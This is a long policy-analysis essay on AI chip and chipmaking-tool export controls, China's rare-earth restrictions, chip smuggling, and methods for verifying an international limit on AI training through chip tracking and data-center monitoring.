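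The bill mainly targets servicing. Lithography and etching machines need constant calibration and new parts, which ASML and Tokyo Electron still provide to advanced Chinese factories but their American competitors are not allowed to. This dependence on servicing makes a stock of chipmaking tools less secure than a stock of battleships. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without the makers' help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would stay in China. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, but Chinese firms already offer some parts, including lasers.

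The rule gives the United States more influence over foreign firms than any government had over foreign armor makers before 1914. But carrying out the threat to cut ASML off from American parts would also cut off TSMC's supply of new machines, and with it Nvidia's supply of chips. Using the rule often would also encourage foreign firms to replace American components, which would gradually put those firms beyond its reach. Washington therefore still needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and the rule mainly gives it more leverage in seeking that cooperation.

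### China's rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also restricts several other minerals used in semiconductors and weapons.

| Announced | China's measure | Position in early December 2026 |
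|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Suspended until Jan 27, 2027, though exporters still need licenses |
| Apr 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Oct 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, some processing equipment and battery materials, and some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until Jan 10, 2027 |

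Many observers saw the 2024 ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April 2025 controls followed President Trump's new tariffs. In October, China extended its controls to foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

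Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the October controls for a year. On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now ends on January 10, the same day the truce expires. China never lifted a separate ban on mineral exports to American military users.

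These short extensions suggest that Beijing values the controls mainly for bargaining. A complete cutoff would do more immediate damage to carmakers and arms manufacturers than to Nvidia, since an accelerator contains very little of these metals. But the American government has to consider all of its industries when deciding how hard to press China on chips, so China can have some influence over that decision without holding a chokepoint in chipmaking.

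Rare earths should be easier to replace than EUV machines, because other countries have deposits and know how to refine them. Those countries have had plenty of warning since 2010, when China restricted exports to Japan during a dispute over islands and prices soared. Yet in 2026 American arms makers were still trying to delay a ban on Chinese magnets in Pentagon purchases that was due to start on January 1, 2027, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026). One of its two authors runs a firm that lobbies for a larger American defense industry, so the article may be too hard on the companies. As with armor plate, private firms will not build an expensive plant without guaranteed orders. General Motors signed long-term contracts with American magnet producers in 2021 and 2025, and the Pentagon could have done the same on a larger scale.

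## How far has denying chips and tools slowed China?

The Netherlands has kept EUV lithography machines out of China since 2019, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022. China's best chip factories are now at least five years behind TSMC. Its best AI models have usually been less than a year behind America's, partly because the chip controls have had many gaps and Washington has twice relaxed them.

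### Seven years of controls

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Washington could demand an American license only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found they did not, according to a source in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Trump administration turned to persuasion instead. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

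| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands lets the EUV license lapse |
| Oct 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips, computers containing them and tools for making them |
| 2023 | The Netherlands restricts the best immersion DUV machines; the US tightens its limits on chips and tools |
| Dec 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| Apr–Aug 2025 | The US blocks sales of Nvidia's H20, then allows them for 15 percent of the revenue |
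| Nov 2025 | The US suspends for a year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies |
| Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | The US allows sales of the much faster H200 for 25 percent of the revenue |
| Nov 2026 | The US restricts chip shipments to Southeast Asia and to data centers that serve Chinese companies |
| Pending | The MATCH Act would restrict more tools, and their servicing, by law |

The October 2022 rules tried to stop China from buying or making the best chips. They used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover chips made abroad with American technology. Americans also needed a license to help produce certain chips in China, according to the history in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

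The first limits covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon designed versions with slower connections and sold them in China. The bureau changed the limits in October 2023 to cover these versions, but Chinese companies had already had a year to buy them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips.

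The December 2024 rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on the software keys that unlock chip design programs. They also extended American controls to more foreign-made tools, but exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore still do some business in China that their American competitors could not.

### The H20 and the H200

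American regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main limit they set in 2023 was 4,800, and Nvidia built the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400. The Trump administration still required a license for it in April 2025, but relented in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

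The H200, which President Trump cleared in December 2025, has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of those to American users, so China could get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply.

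The US administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. That is about 50% more than the 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, its leading model, that Huawei was planning to make in all of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report from September 2025. But Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard, so most of the approved Nvidia chips had apparently not reached China by then. The Chinese government had been discouraging companies from buying American chips, to help Huawei and other domestic makers.

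Nvidia's lawyer told lawmakers that the U.S. Commerce Department had shared its draft conditions with the company, which passed them to two Chinese customers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for comment. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes they suggested.

The administration used other controls to bargain with China. In November 2025, as part of the truce that also suspended some of China's rare-earth controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) paused its rule on affiliates until November 9, 2026. The rule would have made it harder for a blacklisted company to buy through a subsidiary.

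### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian or Singaporean data center and train a model on them over the internet, without importing any chips. The 2022 rules controlled where chips went but did much less to restrict who used them remotely.

The administration moved to limit China's access to AI chips on November 16, 2026, as Trump was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license, although American companies running data centers there do not need one. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement that reflected doubts about the Commerce Department's enforcement.

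A second part of the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires exporters to get a license to supply any data center in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train the largest models. The rule counts connected sites as one, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several of them. If a data center's operator won't identify its customers, the exporter has to assume the worst. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers.

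The law firm also notes that the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. It is too early to know how well the replacement will work. Much depends on how carefully data centers check who owns their customers, and they have little reason to be thorough.

### Has Congress passed the MATCH Act?

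As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools, had not become law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a July attempt to add three export-control measures to that bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signaled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress still had to settle the defense bill's final text.

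Congress has also struggled to pass tougher chip controls. In December 2025 it left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final defense bill after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump.

One of the act's two main parts would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The other would make denial the default for licenses covering tools, parts and servicing at any plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or the foundry Hua Hong. An earlier version also banned sales of a type of etching tool anywhere in China, but its sponsors dropped that ban. ChinaTalk notes that no future president could remove the restrictions without going back to Congress.

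Under the Senate version, the government could extend the 150-day deadline for allies by up to 90 days. If Trump signed the act in late December, the American controls on foreign tools would probably begin between late May and late August 2027. Chinese chipmakers would have until then to stock up on machines and spare parts, as they did before earlier restrictions took effect.

Dutch ministers have been unusually blunt in opposing the MATCH act. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on November 25 (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The European Commission has also called for Congress to scrap the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to the newsletter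 Amuse on X. The newsletter argues that Congress would weaken Trump's negotiating position by deciding in advance which Dutch offers he may accept. The objection is reasonable, but the bill's sponsors mainly worry that Trump might trade the controls away, as he did with those on the H200.

### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with immersion DUV machines, exposing some layers several times to get finer lines. Only about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times. At half the yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and it also has to pay for the extra exposures.

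The 40 percent figure may be out of date. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. If both reports are right, SMIC doubled its yield in one year and then made no progress in almost two. People in the industry may be repeating the old number, or SMIC may have moved on to chips that are harder to make. None of the figures comes from SMIC.

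The gap between factories is easier to measure. TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips in volume in 2018, and TechInsights found a similar SMIC chip on sale in 2022, before the October rules. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC's latest process was better than its 7-nanometer one but still not as fine as the 5-nanometer process TSMC began using in 2020. SMIC's lag behind TSMC had therefore grown from about four years to more than five.

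The gap between TSMC and SMIC may now grow faster. TSMC started making 2-nanometer chips at the end of 2025, while SMIC is running out of ways to get more from its machines. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. They can still improve their designs, connect more chips together and raise their yields, but each of these takes money or electricity.

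Huawei's output has been small by American standards. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg's report implies about 300,000 of the main model alone. Some of these chips used processor dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary before anyone noticed that they were going to Huawei, so they are not evidence of what SMIC could make. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the number of these dies at more than two million. In the second quarter of 2026, Huawei, AMD and Amazon together shipped only about 12 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks.

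### Why the models are only months behind

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of between four and 14 months. This seems hard to square with a five-year gap in chipmaking, but the computing power used to train leading models has grown so fast that even a large shortage translates into a fairly short delay. If a developer has $1/N$ of its rival's computing power, and the amount used in leading models grows by a factor of $g$ each year, its lag in years is roughly

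$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log N}{\log g}$$

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading AI models grew four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power would be about 13 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 18 months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to having a little over 40 percent of the rival's computing power.

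Chinese developers probably have less than that. They can make up some of the difference by using published methods and training on answers from American models. They have also been good at economizing, as DeepSeek showed. But some of the lag might exist even without controls, since American companies started earlier and have more money. The seven-month lag is therefore a poor measure of what the controls have achieved.

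A chip shortage also has many effects that the quality of the best model doesn't measure. Developers need chips to try out ideas and, after training, to serve customers. A country might produce one excellent model and still be unable to run it for hundreds of millions of people or to power a large number of automated workers. Denying China chips probably hurts its ability to experiment and serve users more than it hurts the quality of its best model, though figures for these effects are harder to find.

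### Smuggling

Smugglers have bought restricted chips through companies in third countries and shipped them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, another research institute, estimated that they smuggled 140,000 chips in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A later estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is about 450,000. If both estimates are right, about 310,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2025, roughly as many as Huawei made of its leading model that year. Smuggling was clearly substantial, though the wide range for 2024 makes this comparison a rough one.

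Huang had long played down the problem. On December 1, 2026, after closed-door questioning, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia decided to stop selling to it in October 2025, but its lawyer told Congress that he might not have informed other customers in Southeast Asia about the decision, and some of them may have continued to supply Megaspeed (The Straits Times). If they did, Nvidia's decision would have done less to limit Megaspeed's access to chips.

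A legal trade alongside the illegal one can also make enforcement harder. When no H200 could legally be in China, an inspector who found one there knew someone had broken the rules. Now the inspector has to find out who bought it and whether that buyer had a license. In October 2026, a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to the same article.

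### China's own machines

Chinese chipmakers bought as many foreign tools as they could while they were still allowed to. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's plants had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as three years earlier. This presumably counts only the immersion type, since China has many more of the older kinds. Most of the machines make ordinary chips, but factories can use many of them to make advanced ones.

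This stock weakened the later controls, much as a finished fleet would have weakened an embargo on armor. But the machines still depend on ASML's servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the same article, expects a servicing ban to give Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be Chinese rival to ASML, access to the machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

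China has also begun to make immersion DUV machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from a Shanghai company called Yuliangsheng. It was designed for 28-nanometer chips, though repeated exposures could in principle let it make more advanced ones. Another Chinese maker, SMEE, also has an immersion machine, but as of April 2026 nobody had confirmed that a factory was using it in production, according to Tom's Hardware. Running many such machines reliably and continuously is much harder than getting one to print a pattern.

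The EUV program is more ambitious and further from success. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government aimed for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and needed about 18 years to get from there to chips that customers could sell. China can copy a design that works and hire people who have built it, but it has to replace ASML's mirrors and other specialized parts without their makers' help. British teachers taught Japan most of what it learned about battleships, and Japan still took more than a decade to master hulls and heavy guns.

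China is progressing faster on other tools. Bernstein estimates, in a figure reported by Hindustan Times, that Chinese suppliers' share of the chipmaking equipment China buys rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In ChinaTalk's assessment, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, although they may be slower and Chinese firms could not replace all the foreign ones at once.

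### Keeping the suppliers together

The United States had similar trouble with its allies during the Cold War. From 1949 it coordinated restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that made decisions unanimously. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) argues that allied governments cooperated best when the list of banned goods was short and clearly military, and resisted when Washington tried to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. In the 1970s the United States also asked for many exceptions for its own exporters, which led its allies to take the rules less seriously.

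In 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline to Western Europe, President Ronald Reagan tried to force European companies that made pipeline equipment with American technology to follow American export controls. This was an early version of what the Foreign Direct Product Rule does now. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan gave up after five months.

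The MATCH Act has a better chance of forcing compliance than the pipeline sanctions had. The Dutch government cannot simply tell ASML to ignore American rules, because ASML needs light sources made in California. But the bill repeats some of the mistakes Mastanduno describes. A nationwide ban on immersion DUV machines would affect much civilian business. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without more machines.

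The H200 decision also makes Dutch cooperation harder to secure. American officials are asking ASML to give up sales so that China cannot make AI chips, while the US government takes a share of the revenue from selling China better chips than it can make. Dutch ministers can reasonably suspect that the policy has as much to do with American companies' profits as with security. Supporters of the bill think American toolmakers are the ones being treated unfairly, because they have already had to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories.

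### A longer lead or a stronger rival?

Supporters of the controls point to SMIC's low yields and lack of EUV machines, and argue that the lead is worth having even if some chips still reach China. Critics answer that the controls are helping China build the industry they were meant to hold back. Huang says that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market to grow in. Zhang reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, makes a similar argument about Chinese toolmakers. Both men have a commercial interest in the matter, though they may still be right.

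Supporters and critics of the controls disagree mainly about what China would have done without them. Its government had wanted an independent chip industry long before 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security stressed in 2024, and had set up a large national chip fund in 2014. But Chinese toolmakers lacked customers, because a factory that could buy from ASML or Applied Materials had no reason to risk its production on an unproven local tool. The controls gave factories a reason to buy local tools, and gave toolmakers the chance to learn from real production. Private firms likewise built armor plants in the 1890s once a government had promised them orders. So the critics are probably right that the controls helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, who were already close to their foreign rivals.

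Their case is weaker for EUV. China would have wanted its own machine anyway, and a lack of customers is less of an obstacle to building one. If ASML had delivered the machine it was licensed to sell in 2018, and then others, SMIC could by now have several years' experience with them. Losing those sales cost ASML little, because other customers want more EUV machines than it can make.

The controls on AI chips are the hardest to judge, since the United States has never applied them consistently for long. Selling chips while withholding tools can be a coherent policy, because the sales could take customers away from Huawei and make it less urgent for China to build its own chip factories. But Beijing can prevent this by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, as it seems to have done with the H20 and H200, and accepting American chips only when it needs them.

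Banning new DUV machines and servicing would cost more than the EUV refusal did. China still accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some American and Japanese toolmakers depend on it even more. Hindustan Times argues that losing this revenue would cut into the research that keeps them ahead. ASML could probably absorb the loss because it has so much unmet demand elsewhere, but the others may have fewer customers waiting. The ban would do the most damage in its first year or two, before Chinese firms learned to maintain the machines themselves. It therefore makes more sense if the next few years will decide the competition in AI than if the competition will last for decades.

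## Could control of chips support an agreed limit on AI?

An agreed limit on AI would bind both the United States and China, unlike American export controls. No such agreement exists, but since 2024 researchers have worked out in some detail how rival governments could verify compliance with one by counting and monitoring AI chips. Their methods look promising for clusters of 100,000 chips, doubtful for clusters of 10,000 that someone is trying to hide, and poor for anything much smaller.

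### The proposal

Chips are physical objects that come from a few factories, so they are harder to copy and send abroad than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) built its argument on this difference. Governments can detect large clusters because these need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. They can also keep people from getting chips, and can measure computing power far more easily than algorithms. The paper suggested measures including an international registry of AI chips, physical limits on how developers link chips together, and a system in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

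*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals and divides verification into three tasks. Governments have to make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, find existing chips that their owners have not declared, and check that monitored chips do only permitted work. All three have to succeed, because a developer with enough undeclared chips could ignore whatever happened at the monitored sites.

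### How many chips would a cap allow?

Some proposals cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others cap how many operations a cluster can do per second. The number of chips needed to reach a training cap is

$$N = \frac{C}{s\,u\,t}$$

where $C$ is the cap, $s$ is a chip's top speed, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and $t$ is the length of the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose each H100 runs at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days. It then does about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 290,000 chips.

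The table applies this to caps that Koopmanschap and Barten list from four proposals. It uses the DIGITIMES forecast of 26 million accelerators shipped in 2027 as yearly output and treats each as an H100. Many will be considerably faster, so the true shares are probably smaller.

| Proposed cap | H100s needed to reach it | Share of 2027 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations per training run | 290 | 0.001% |
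| 10²⁵ operations per training run | 2,900 | 0.01% |
| 10²⁷ operations per training run | 290,000 | 1.1% |
| 10¹⁹ operations per second | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 0.4% |

Even the most generous cap corresponds to about 1 percent of a year's chip output. A registry that lost track of one chip in a thousand would miss 26,000 chips in 2027, enough for almost nine simultaneous training runs at the 10²⁵ limit. Naval treaties could work with much rougher counts, because a single secret battleship would have added a tenth to Japan's permitted fleet.

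The draft treaty sets the lowest training cap in the table and would also cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. A limit that strict depends on moving nearly all chips into a manageable number of monitored sites.

### From the factory to the buyer

Registration would start at the factory, because so few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could compare the number of finished accelerators with the wafers and memory stacks that went into them, so anyone hiding chips would have to falsify records at several companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret today. Under their scheme, a plant whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

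This would be harder to arrange in China, where SMIC makes Huawei's chips and other governments would need inspectors inside the plant. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls, says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. If that is right, Huawei alone shipped enough chips in six months to exceed every cap in the table, even though some are slower than an H100.

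Each chip also needs an identity that its owner cannot easily change. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into every data-center processor during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays a report by The Register. But Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret keys. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware instead. They report up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests, and a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

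Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. An accelerator may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. Servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A registry based only on sales records would still have listed them in Malaysia.

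### Can a chip prove where it is?

In 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, published a study of ways to check a chip's location. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and one type of geolocation, which times signals, met all four criteria. Satellite positioning was not secure enough, and neither was inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

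In the timing method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after $t$ seconds can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. The result is only as good as the chip's identity, however, because the server has to know which chip is answering.

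CSET compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise still thinks timing has "serious limitations", and CSET wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results. For example, a chip that is switched off cannot respond, so timing cannot show where it is.

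Location checks might work better under a treaty than under export controls. American officials cannot follow up a suspicious signal by visiting a data center in China, but a treaty could give inspectors that right.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's rules

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips they export. They would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is only a company's word, so the reliability of the location checks depends heavily on which methods regulators would accept. The bill does not require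 a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the CSET study and Nvidia's tracking software make Foster's account plausible.

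In November 2026 the act was in the Senate's version of the unfinished defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect. That bill would be more useful than the act for enforcing a limit on AI, but it would give other countries more reason to fear that Washington could shut down their data centers.

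On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to only some of these companies. The customer installs a program that collects data from its servers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can confirm cryptographically that they are genuine. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

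In its announcement, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The software covered just over 100,000 processors, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

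Reports also conflict on how much Nvidia can see. TecnoAndroid says the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, while TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, says the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Either way, a company that diverts chips is unlikely to install the software on them. For this reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the original, voluntary version would do much against smuggling. The new rule can help only with companies that still want something from Nvidia.

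Even a chip's correct location reveals little about who is renting it, as a critic of the act pointed out in Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*.

### Finding data centers

A large data center is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible sites of different sizes would be if nobody tried to conceal them.

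| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The figure of 10 megawatts for the smallest site that satellites can reliably find comes from a single study. Its image classifier recognized every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. Electricity records would be of limited help in finding them, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night.

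More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, but the data centers it has located hold only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only for the largest centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for three clusters at the highest training cap in the earlier table. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of 100,000 chips difficult to conceal, but would not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or more.

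### Checking what the chips do

To verify a cap on training, inspectors need to know what the chips at a declared site are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Security features inside the chips could record their activity. Devices outside the chips could copy the data that passes between them, or measure power use. The other three ways rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

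Records alone are weak evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, says that an operator could probably falsify a simple log of which models a data center had trained or run. A better log would include the training data, the settings and regular saved copies of the model. Inspectors could then start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training on computers they trusted, and see whether they got the next copy. If a fraction $f$ of the stretches in a log are false and the inspectors repeat $n$ of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is

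$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5 percent of the logged stretches of work are false and inspectors repeat 60 stretches, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is about 95 percent. This assumes that the inspectors can recognize a false stretch when they repeat it, which is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. They would also have to compare the logged work with the site's power use to check that no work was missing from the log.

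Baker and colleagues think governments could become confident in such a system, but only after substantial research. They expect that both the on-chip and off-chip methods could be circumvented until then. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Inspection would also expose secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman identify in arms control generally. A company would not want a rival government's inspectors to copy a model that might be worth billions of dollars. The proposals therefore keep models and data encrypted or inside a secure site, which makes the checks less intrusive but harder to build.

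### Algorithms, stocks and other uses

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. If the number fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 100,000 chips when governments signed a treaty would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. By then, satellites could no longer reliably find a site large enough to break the treaty. Governments could lower the treaty's cap as algorithms improved, but they would have to enforce it on clusters they could not find.

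An agreement could also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review large training runs for prohibited methods. These reviews could catch a developer who invented such a method at a small secret site and then used it at a large monitored one. They would not help if the developer also did the final training in secret. A cap therefore looks more like a way to gain several years than a permanent solution.

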